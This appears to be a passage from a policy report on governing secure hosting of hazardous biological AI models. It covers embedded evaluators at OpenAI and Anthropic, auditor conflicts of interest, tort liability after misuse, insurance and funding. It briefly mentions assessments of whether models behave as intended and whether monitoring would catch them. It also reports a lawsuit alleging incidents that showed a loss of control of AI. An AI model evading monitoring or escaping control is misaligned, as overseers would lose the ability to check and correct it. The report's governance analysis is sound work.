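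OpenAI has gone less far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds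 that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The assessors did win some useful protections. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,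 promised.

What these assessments cover matters more for biological hosting than the dispute over Slack. OpenAI's assessors will examine whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would catch them if they did not. The announced plans do not cover how OpenAI decides which biologists to admit, so all four assessors could finish satisfied without learning whether the company had unfairly refused a rival's virologist.

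The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, comes closer to covering this. It commits them to using an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether their controls work, and it lists biosecurity among the risks. But National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make compliance easier to check, although a company that missed one would face no legal penalty.

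States can compel companies by law. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside assessors, but as passed it did not require an independent audit. In November the state sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has yet to test that claim. But a court can order a company to hand over documents, which an invited evaluator cannot do.

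### Who checks the evaluators?

An auditor with its own conflicts of interest could lend credibility to a host that does not deserve it. In September, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on this issue, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to use evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. They also want funding arrangements that would let an evaluator survive after publishing bad news.

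Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would struggle to meet those conditions. Anthropic chose the consultancy and is paying for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but the partnership gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

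Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, raises a similar question. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that can refuse such an offer is not clearly under the developer's control, but one that hoped to be bought might write a more lenient report.

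*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises nonprofit evaluators too, describing a small field in which the same people and donors move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. The follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the forum's formal standard overlooks pending job offers and the hope of being invited back. Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and owns no shares in AI companies itself, but neither rule changes who its donors are. Critics who see capture everywhere still need to show that it has changed a finding, but an evaluator that depends on the host for its next invitation has an obvious reason to be tactful.

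Changing who picks and pays the auditor can make audits more honest. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors hired by factories to measure their pollution routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The gain might be smaller for an AI host, because its auditor would have to judge matters much less definite than pollution levels. The Belfer Center's plan for government-licensed auditors could use this method if the government, rather than the host, chose the auditor.

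### The developers' reply

Developers can argue that their interests already favour caution. If a customer used GPT-Rosalind to make a weapon, OpenAI's reputation would be badly damaged, whereas a member of an outside committee might suffer no damage at all. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to turn away dangerous applicants.

A developer's concern for its reputation is a good answer to the worry that it will admit anyone who pays, but it does little to help the rival scientist or the safety tester get access. A disaster would make headlines, while few people would hear about a vaccine project that never started because its leader could not get access. Concern for reputation may even give the company a reason to refuse the tester, whose findings could embarrass it.

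Developers also know their models best, and outsiders can misread a result or recommend a safeguard that does not work. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's.

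That experience is a reason to give outsiders more time and better access. Deciding whether a virologist has a genuine project also requires little knowledge of how the model works internally. A developer's engineers could explain to an access committee what the model can do, then leave before the vote.

### Comparing the remedies

Publishing refusal statistics would be the easiest remedy, and every existing host could start now. A host could report how many rivals, academics and safety testers applied, how many it admitted and how long they waited. Small numbers would limit what readers could conclude. Suppose a host normally refuses 20% of qualified applicants and turns down three of the five who work for competitors. A fair host would refuse at least three out of five about 6% of the time, so the figures would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of bias. If the host had refused 30 out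 of 50 such applicants, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

Appeals help the individual applicant, provided that the people who hear them can see the evidence behind the refusal. They correct only wrongful refusals, because applicants who are admitted don't appeal. A host that approved too many paying customers could therefore have none of its decisions overturned.

A separate access committee could prevent both kinds of error, since it would decide before anyone gained or lost access. Its members would need to declare their interests, as on the proposed Pathogen Data Board. But the host could still suspend an approved scientist later over a supposed security problem, and GISAID's disputes show how much power that leaves the host.

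Outside audits address what happens after admission. A useful auditor would pick its own sample of applications, including some the host had refused, and compare how the host treated similar applicants. It would also check who had opened the logs and why. Audits come too late to stop the first unfair decision, and they matter only if someone acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-run evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions. A host could agree in advance that a serious finding would suspend its power to refuse applicants until it had fixed the problem.

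Giving a third party custody of the model is the most thorough remedy for a developer's conflicts of interest, because the developer could no longer read a rival's queries or lock out a critic. But the new host would have interests of its own, so third-party custody makes most sense for a specialised model whose developer competes with the people who need it, such as a vaccine company with an unusually good model of viral mutations. Developers are unlikely to hand over general models. For those, the most practical arrangement is an outside committee that decides who gets access and an auditor, chosen by someone else, who can check that the company carried out those decisions.

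## Who is liable when an approved researcher misuses a model

Suppose a secure environment admits a virologist with a real university post, a grant and good references. She uses its model to find mutations that help a respiratory virus evade immunity, gets a few of them past the output reviewer, and builds and releases the virus, killing two hundred people. She is the most to blame, but she can't compensate the victims' families, so they look for someone who can.

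Victims of an attack could sue the researcher's university, the model's developer, the committee that admitted her, or the host. The university would probably not be liable for the attack itself, because employers are generally responsible only for what their staff do as part of the job. The host is more exposed to liability because it held the dangerous material and had agreed to control it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, as the default way the United States governs advanced AI. Most tort law is state law, so the chances of families suing after an attack would depend partly on the state where they sued. Newer AI laws would do little to help them. As passed, California's SB 53, for example, lets the state seek penalties from large developers but gives victims no right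 to compensation.

### What the families would have to prove

The usual claim would be negligence, which has four parts:

- *Duty*: the law required the host to take care to protect people like the victims.
- *Breach*: the host took less care than a reasonable host would have.
- *Causation*: the breach led to the harm, and the link is close enough for the law to hold the host responsible.
- *Damage*: the victims suffered a loss that the law compensates.

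The closest precedent on duty of care comes from the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2011). Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, was the first to die. His widow, Maureen, sued the US government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. She alleged that the anthrax had come from their laboratories, that samples had been missing from the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick since at least 1992, and that security was poor.

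The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit found no clear answer in Florida law and referred the question to the state's Supreme Court. That court ruled for Mrs Stevens by four votes to one on 30 October 2008. In *United States of America vs. Maureen Stevens*, Anstead (2008) held for the majority that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the public reasonable care to stop anyone from intercepting and spreading them. Anyone who creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must manage it carefully, and the duty grows with the risk. The laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax, and the public could not protect itself once it was loose.

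A host could argue that it is more like a car dealer than an anthrax laboratory. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that US courts have not made dealers check whether their customers have valid driving licences, because selling cars is ordinary and socially accepted. The host could also point out that a design on a screen can't infect anyone until someone builds it. The victims' families would answer that nobody builds a secure environment for ordinary material, and that the host vetted its users because it foresaw this kind of crime. Their answer is strong for a BDL-4 dataset but weaker for a general protein model that a developer restricted only as a precaution.

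The Florida ruling binds only Florida's courts, and it concerned germs rather than software. Judge Wells, dissenting, would have limited the duty to people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be hurt by contact with the material. On that view, the host might owe no duty to a stranger who caught the virus on a train.

### Breach, causation and damage

The law requires reasonable care, so a host that made every sensible check and was still deceived has a good defence. The virologist's post and grant were real, so admitting her was probably not negligent. The families would have a stronger case if they could show that the reviewer approved her export without reading it, or that staff ignored alerts about her queries. In the anthrax case, the family's lawyer claimed to have found minimal vetting of scientists, weak security and haphazard inventory controls, according to ABA Journal's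 *US Settles Suit with Anthrax Victim's Family for $2.5 Million*. A court could also compare the host's checks with the NTI framework or the Biosecurity Data Levels, which are not law but give the families' lawyers a list of precautions a careful host might have taken.

Causation would probably be the hardest part. If the host's precautions were meant to prevent exactly the crime the virologist committed, the host would have a weak argument that her crime broke the link between its mistake and the deaths. A better defence is that she could have succeeded without the model. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. Suppose the model raised her chance of building a working virus from 10% to 15%. If she succeeded, the probability that she needed the model is only one in three, and the families should lose. If it raised her chance from 10% to 25%, the probability is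 60%, and they could win. Nobody can currently measure these chances well, and a court would also look at what she did with the model's answers.

Tracing the virus to the host might be difficult too. Genetic tests linked the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, controlled at Fort Detrick. But *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 Million* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) reports that as many as 219 people had access to spores from that flask. The FBI concluded that Ivins was the attacker, but its evidence was circumstantial, and he killed himself before any trial. Government lawyers then said in a court filing that his containment laboratory lacked the equipment to make the powder, and had to withdraw the claim. A host's logs might show more clearly who designed what, unless the attacker had also used an open model that kept no logs.

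Deaths and illnesses count as damage, but most of the cost of an outbreak may fall on people who never get sick, and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England. An English court later rejected claims from farmers whose animals were not infected but who lost money because of restrictions on moving livestock. A court might also reject a claim from a restaurant that closed during an outbreak.

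### How the anthrax case ended

The 2008 ruling allowed the Stevens lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether anyone had been negligent, and no court ever did. The family had sought $50 million, according to PBS's *$50 Million Anthrax Lawsuit Settled* (2011). In November 2011, when the judge was about to decide whether to dismiss the case or send it to trial, the government settled for $2.5 million and admitted no fault.

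Legal fees could take up to $625,000 of the settlement, and the family had to return all the protected documents. As Wiser and colleagues point out, this kept many papers about the biological weapons programme out of public view. The family's lawsuit was the only one over the 22 victims to get that far. The case supports the idea that a host has a duty to strangers, but it suggests that victims may wait eight years for a modest payment and that other laboratories may learn little from what went wrong.

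### Would the host be liable without any fault?

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying strict liability to advanced AI, as US law does to activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The article gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the activity caused the harm but not that anyone was careless.

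Courts may not agree. Ramakrishnan notes that they have generally refused to impose this kind of liability on people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. Selling a gun, for example, does not trigger it, because the danger comes from the gun's improper use. An influential summary of US tort law also excludes activities in common use, and dangerous AI capabilities may become common as more developers acquire them. That exclusion matters less for a secure environment, which would hold models that few people have. But the courts' reluctance to hold distributors liable remains an obstacle, because the host only gave the virologist access to the model she misused.

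Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would discourage useful work. A host would have to pay for every misuse but would earn nothing from most of the lives its users' vaccines saved, so it would turn away scientists the public would want it to admit. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise the useful work. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough, because they would have to reward particular answers to particular users.

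In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. The bill would make developers strictly liable when their most powerful general models cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover the attack in the opening example if the researcher had used a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

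The bill excludes narrow tools, so it would probably not cover ESM3 or Evo 2. It also exempts universities and infrastructure providers. If OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-Rosalind to a university consortium and the consortium let the virologist's export through, OpenAI would be liable under the bill and the consortium would not. A developer would then have another reason to host its models itself. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, considers a developer that gives its weights to a university, which then modifies them carelessly. He thinks the developer should not be liable unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Under that rule, a developer could reduce its legal risk by choosing a competent host.

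### How much each host could be made to pay

A large company has the most to lose in an ordinary lawsuit. Its terms of service can limit what customers claim from it, but they don't bind a stranger who caught the virus. This exposure gives the company a strong reason to take care, at least up to the point where the damages would bankrupt it. The company could weaken that incentive by putting the secure environment in a subsidiary with few assets.

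A US agency has more legal protection than a private host. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not under strict liability. Its discretionary-function exception also protects officials' policy choices, even bad ones. The exception applies if the rules left the official a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves weighing public aims, such as security against cost. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family's suit over a vaccine that gave their baby polio proceed because they alleged that officials had skipped mandatory steps in approving it.

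The agency would therefore probably be immune from liability for choosing to buy more computers instead of hiring more guards, but not for a reviewer's failure to make a compulsory inspection. This gives the agency a reason to write vague rules, since a rule that leaves everything to judgement is harder to break. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, want rules that require as little judgement as possible.

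Two other features of US law weaken the pressure on an agency. The act excludes injuries suffered abroad, so it would not help most victims of a pandemic. The Treasury also usually pays from a central fund, so a claim may barely affect the agency's own budget. The act does not protect the universities and companies that run most national laboratories, but the Department of Energy often agrees to cover their legal costs.

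An international organisation may be entirely immune from lawsuits. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the US courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. The UN later apologised and proposed a $400 million relief effort, but countries gave only a small part of the money. An international AI host could avoid repeating this by waiving its immunity for such claims and setting aside money to pay them.

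| Host | What victims might collect | What pushes the host to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | Large sums, if they prove their case | Its own money and reputation |
| US agency | Treasury money, but nothing for protected choices or injuries abroad | Mainly Congress and public criticism |
| Nonprofit | Its insurance and the little it owns | Its reputation and survival |
| International organisation | Whatever it or its members agree to pay | Mainly its members and its reputation |

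### What insurance might cost

Insurance could cover damages that a host lacks the money to pay. Suppose a host has 500 users, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a catastrophe does $10 billion of harm. The chance of a catastrophe in any year is then about 0.5%, so the expected loss is $50 million a year, or $100,000 per user.

These figures are assumptions, and the answer changes in proportion to each of them.

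| Change to the assumptions | Expected loss per year | Per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $100,000 |
| 50 users instead of 500 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| A 1 in 1,000,000 chance per user | $5 million | $10,000 |
| A 1 in 10,000 chance per user | $500 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion of harm | $5 million | $10,000 |
| $1 trillion of harm, as in a severe pandemic | $5 billion | $10 million |

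The expected loss would be $50,000 a year if all three original figures were ten times too high, and $50 billion if they were all ten times too low. The number of users is easy to count, but nobody has good data on the other two. The anthrax case had one culprit among 219 people, but that proportion is not a usable estimate of the misuse rate. Investigators looked at that flask only because an attack had come from it, and many other laboratories have handled pathogens without any attack.

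The premium could be lower or higher than the expected loss. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so if victims could prove negligence in one attack out of five, its expected payments would be $10 million a year. The victims would bear the other $40 million. But the insurer must have $10 billion available every year, including the first. If investors wanted an extra 2% a year for committing that money, the cost would rise by $200 million a year.

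A small nonprofit can't pay either bill. Even the $50 million is about seven times what NAIRR's operations centre receives in an average year. Without insurance, such a host also has too little financial reason to spend money on safety. Suppose better vetting would halve the chance of an attack, saving society an average of $25 million a year. A nonprofit with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and better vetting would save it $50,000. Its staff may care deeply about preventing an attack, but the threat of a lawsuit gives them little extra reason to pay for better vetting.

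The same calculation can help a court judge breach, because US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If a second output reviewer cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance of an attack by a tenth, the expected saving would be $5 million, and a host that refused to hire one would look careless.

### Putting a price on risky research

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed adding the expected harm from a risky experiment to its budget. They were responding to experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The benefits of such research are very hard to quantify, and the risks somewhat easier. A funder could therefore ask experts to price the risk and leave scientists to judge whether the work was still worth doing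 at the higher cost.

The price could become part of a secure environment's access decision. Under the assumptions above, a vaccine project that needed two users for a year would pay an extra $200,000. If a less hazardous model carried a hundredth of the risk, the charge for using it instead would be $2,000, which would give the team a reason to ask whether it needed the more dangerous one.

Compulsory liability insurance is one way to set the price. Farquhar and colleagues propose that legislators make laboratories liable for certain accidents even without negligence, because complex research can make it hard to prove who was at fault, as at Pirbright. Insurers would then compete to estimate the risk and could charge less to laboratories with better safety equipment. Insurers would need persuading because the market would be small, the risks are hard to model, and a global pandemic could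 bankrupt even the largest insurer. But they already sell terrorism insurance, and a government could help pay for the necessary risk models.

Compulsory insurance suits accidents better than crimes. If a terrorist used a published paper, the victims would face a long legal dispute over whether its authors were responsible. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a central body could assess the risk and charge the laboratory in advance, so that nobody would have to prove who caused an attack. This suits deliberate misuse of a model much better than insurance does. The weakness is that laboratories would lobby the body for a low charge and, unlike an insurer, it would not lose money by agreeing.

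### Who else could share the bill?

A host could ask each user's university to promise to repay it for any damage the user causes. The university knows its staff better than the host does, and the promise would give it a reason to supervise them. However, few universities could pay $10 billion, and the law may bar many public ones from making an open-ended promise. Poorer institutions would lose access first. The Future of Life Institute's bill would also void contracts that force others to cover the liability of the developer of a powerful general model.

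Some of the organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies, including the small dataset foundation and the international vaccine funder, already worry about liability. Without a standard licence, each has to negotiate its own terms on who would pay.

The nuclear industry has a larger liability arrangement. When US companies began to build reactors in the 1950s, insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get and limited their liability beyond it. Under later versions, reactor owners together promised to cover further losses, and by 2017 this shared coverage exceeded $10 billion. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an accident could strain the whole industry at once, because the owners don't have to set the money aside beforehand. They suggest that catastrophe bonds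 might be safer, since investors put up the money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens.

AI hosts could not copy the nuclear industry's pool directly because there would be too few hosts. The owners of about 100 reactors can share a $10 billion loss at $100 million per reactor, but five hosts would owe $2 billion each. The government would have to provide most of the cover. It could require each host to buy, say, $100 million of private insurance. It could then pay claims above that amount, up to a fixed limit, and charge each host a fee based on its risk.

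A safe harbour would protect a host from liability if it met an agreed standard. The United States has something similar for anti-terrorism products. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security can approve a product, which limits its seller's liability after a terrorist attack to a set amount of insurance. A safe harbour for AI hosts could require the NTI checks, a trusted research environment and a yearly audit. But some controls on the Biosecurity Data Level list don't work well yet, so a standard written now might protect hosts that adopted weak controls.

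### Does protection make hosts careless?

Critics of these schemes argue that people take more risks when someone else pays. Farquhar and colleagues say the nuclear law can encourage excessive risk when it covers operators for everything above their private insurance. An AI host with the same cover would have little more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $100 million one. Victims might also get less if the law capped their claims without creating a fund to cover the rest.

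Supporters can reply that the threat of a $10 billion lawsuit does not make a host with $20 million much more careful. It may instead persuade responsible organisations not to host, leaving the job to those who understand the danger least. The history of vaccines offers some support for this. Lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the US market, and in 1986 Congress limited claims against the rest and set up a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting this protection with reviving vaccine development. But the Food and Drug Administration already checked vaccines before anyone could sell them, so the public did not depend on lawsuits for safety, whereas hosts of biological AI models have no such regulator.

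Liability protection can still leave a host with some incentive to prevent misuse. The host could pay the first part of any loss, for instance $5 million, and a higher fee if inspectors found problems. The law could withdraw the protection from a host that ignored obvious warnings. Even this limited liability would give a small nonprofit reason to be careful, because losing $5 million might threaten its survival.

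Another problem with full liability is that it rewards ignorance. Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings could become evidence against them. He concludes that courts can't control these risks alone and that governments or neutral experts need to check developers before harm occurs. A host has the same incentive, since detailed logs and candid reports about near misses would help the families' lawyers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise a laboratory's premium for reporting an accident. A safe harbour could go further by protecting hosts that report a suspicious export within days, but not those that hide it.

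## Who pays for the environment

Even a host that is never sued must cover its running costs for as long as its models are dangerous. Who funds the host affects which scientists can afford to use the environment and what happens to the models if the host runs short of money.

### What costs money

The people Carter and Butchello interviewed expected a platform to be expensive to set up and maintain. They mentioned the costs of computing, building APIs, updating software, and supporting users and developers. An organization that hosts hazardous material also needs people to vet applicants and review results, lawyers to write agreements, and outside auditors.

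The small organisations in the case studies had as much trouble with legal work as with computing. The small dataset foundation found that no single licence suited all the scientists who supplied its data, and it spent considerable time and legal fees on a solution. It also pays continuing hosting bills, and its staff must check that each use complies with the supplier's conditions. These burdens slowed the foundation but did not stop it, though they may stop university groups. Rivera calls cost the most significant practical barrier to managed access for academic developers, who often release their models openly.

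The national laboratories absorbed the same costs because taxpayers had already paid for their computers, lawyers and security staff. Serving many outside users would require more of all three, so the laboratories' experience does not show that hosting is cheap.

### A sample budget

Renting 64 of Nvidia's H100 processors for a year would cost a host about $1.54 million. This estimate covers 560,640 processor-hours at $2.74 each, the price of completed rentals from specialised cloud companies in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That many processors would let several teams adapt existing models, but it is far too few to train the largest ones from scratch.

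The other figures below are assumptions, with each employee costing $160,000 a year including benefits and overheads.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 64 processors | $1.54 million |
| Three engineers for the system and its API | $480,000 |
| Three biologists to vet users and review results | $480,000 |
| Storage, software and automated security alerts | $260,000 |
| Legal agreements and export-control advice | $120,000 |
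| Outside audit | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **$3 million** |

The total leaves out insurance, which could cost more than everything else combined. It also assumes that the engineers respond to alerts at night. Keeping a security analyst on duty around the clock would take about five more people and add $800,000.

Letting users retrain models makes the computing bill large. If users only sent queries to one model the size of the largest ESM3, a single machine with eight processors could hold it, and computing would cost about $190,000. The total would then fall to about $1.65 million, most of it for staff.

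The choice of supplier also affects the cost. The $2.74 rate comes from smaller cloud companies, which may not offer the security that a hazardous model needs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which was due for an update in October, listed an H100 in the United States at $5.19 an hour. At that rate, the 64 processors would cost $2.9 million and the whole environment almost $4.4 million. For a newer chip, the B200, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work charged only about 4% more than its ordinary one, so moving to a more restricted site need not add much for a host already paying a large provider's prices.

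### What a real environment costs

These figures can be checked against funding for OpenSAFELY, the English system for research on patient records. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford University team that runs the platform, reports that in October 2023 NHS England committed £4 million (roughly $5 million) a year to pay for 50 projects a year. That is up to about $100,000 per project, compared with $60,000 under the sample budget if it also supported 50.

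OpenSAFELY leaves the records in their suppliers' data centres, and its statistical work needs much less specialised computing than training an AI model. It still costs more than the sample budget, which suggests that six specialists and a few contracts may not be enough for a busy service. A biosecurity host with a handful of approved projects could manage with a smaller team, but each project would then cost more.

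### Five ways to pay

| Source of money | Poorly funded researchers | If the money stops |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own funds | Get in free only if the developer sponsors them | The developer may end access or sell the model |
| Yearly government grants | Can get in free if the programme covers them | Access may close until officials agree a new budget |
| User fees | Need a grant or a waiver | The host must raise its fees or cut staff |
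| Philanthropy | Can get in free if they fit the donor's purpose | The host needs another donor |
| An endowment | Can get in free, up to the number of places it funds | Spending usually shrinks before it stops |

A large developer can pay for access from its commercial revenue, as OpenAI does for Rosalind Biodefense. This is the quickest method, since nobody has to wait for a legislature or a foundation. But the developer can end the sponsorship when its priorities change, and a scientist who relied on it may have no grant to replace it.

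Government grants suit a service that the public needs but few users could afford. For example, the Office for National Statistics lets approved researchers use its data free of charge, according to the UK TRE Community's *TRE sustainability and operations* (2023), notes from a meeting of British operators of trusted research environments (TREs). The operators also noted that some funders support TREs for three to five years for specific projects. Such grants can leave a host without money for basic security work between projects, and a dangerous model may outlast several grants.

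A fixed grant also exposes the host to changes in the price of computing. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. For the 64 processors in the sample budget, that increase would add about $364,000 a year, more than the cost of two biologists. Even a host with enough money might not have been able to rent them right away, because half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of that size had sold out. A host could sign a longer contract to fix its price, but it would need a grant that lasted as long.

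### What happened when OpenSAFELY began to charge

The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (December 2024) described the platform as free and counted 181 projects from 32 organisations. NHS England now charges each project team £25,000 a year, excluding tax. Fifty teams would bring in £1.25 million a year, less than a third of the £4 million a year that NHS England committed in 2023. The fee therefore seems to supplement public funding rather than replace it.

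Even a partial fee can exclude people. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* asks applicants for evidence that they have the money or will have it before they start. Teams without the money may still apply, but they should look for funding at the same time and ask any existing funder to change their grant. This may be easy for a large research group, but a doctoral student with a good idea and no grant may have nobody to ask.

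Projects that are already under way have a similar problem. UK TRE Community's *Building a Cost recovery model TREs* (2023) records another 2023 meeting, where British operators discussed how to charge projects that had never budgeted for a TRE. The staff who keep an environment safe are harder to charge to a project's grant than computing, which funders can pay for by invoice. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had central funds for cloud computing, but it could borrow staff time from other teams to support its TREs for only about 18 months while it looked for a lasting solution.

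Fees would be particularly awkward for hazardous biology because the host is supposed to turn people away, and a host that depended on fees would have a financial reason to be less strict. If the sample environment had 50 projects, each would have to pay $60,000 to cover the full cost. If ten could not pay, the other 40 would owe $75,000 each. If a strict access committee admitted only 20 projects, the price would rise to $150,000 each.

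### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for work that ordinary research grants underfund. Before it had steady funding, the OpenSAFELY team expanded partly by using spare capacity in other teams' grants. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, then gave it £2.3 million specifically to stabilise its core staff and build shared tools. Public research funders added £1.8 million to bring in more users, but the growth in users quickly depleted the money. The Bennett Institute recalls that "things got very close" as COVID-19 funding dried up, before NHS England stepped in.

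Wellcome has since promised much more. The Bennett Institute's *Game-changing new funding from Wellcome for OpenSAFELY and mental health data* (2025) announced £17 million in two parts, each with its own purpose. Restricting funds this way protects the intended work from other demands, but it can prevent a host from moving money to an urgent security problem. A donor may also influence whom the host admits or criticises.

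OpenSAFELY now has several funders. Wellcome supports the core platform, NHS England pays for its own service on that platform, and the Peter Bennett Foundation covers core costs at the institute, according to OpenSAFELY's *Fund us*. This spreads the funding risk only partly, because each funder supports a different part and the service needs all of them.

### Microsoft's endowment for IBBIS

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store and distribute the restricted data from Microsoft's DNA-screening study "in perpetuity". An endowment is a fund that invests its money and spends a small share each year so that it can last indefinitely. Microsoft did not disclose the amount in its account of the arrangement.

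Microsoft took the idea from the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University, which began in 2014 with funding from Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his wife Mary. Roughly every five years, a standing committee asks a panel of experts to report on the state of AI. The endowment is meant to fund the study for as long as the university exists.

Both programmes have modest and fairly predictable costs. Stanford's pays for meetings and reports, while the IBBIS programme keeps files and reviews requests for them. If a programme like the one at IBBIS cost $120,000 a year, it would need a $3 million endowment paying out 4% a year. The sample environment costs $3 million a year, so it would need $75 million at the same payout rate.

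Even $75 million would not guarantee a steady budget. If the investments lost a fifth of their value, a 4% payout would fall from $3 million to $2.4 million. The fund would also have to keep up with the price of processors, which has recently risen much faster than most prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that rents for H100 processors rose 35% in 2026 and those for the newer H200 rose 160%.

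However, a permanent fund may be unnecessary. A model that is dangerous today could become harmless once better defences exist, or pointless to guard once equivalent models are public. If investments earned 4% a year above inflation, about $25 million would support the sample environment for ten years, a third of the cost of supporting it forever. The donor could then decide whether to renew. A ten-year fund would suit a single model better than a growing collection of pathogen data, which is likely to need protection for longer.

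### Who recommends what

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay private or public bodies to build a compliant TRE, which could then charge usage fees to support its operations. They propose the public money so that small laboratories can comply with the new rules. But their scheme would require any laboratory that produced BDL-3 data to use a TRE, so the laboratory would have to pay any usage fee to do the research. If the fee were as high as OpenSAFELY's, the smallest groups might be unable to afford it, which would defeat the purpose of the subsidy for them.

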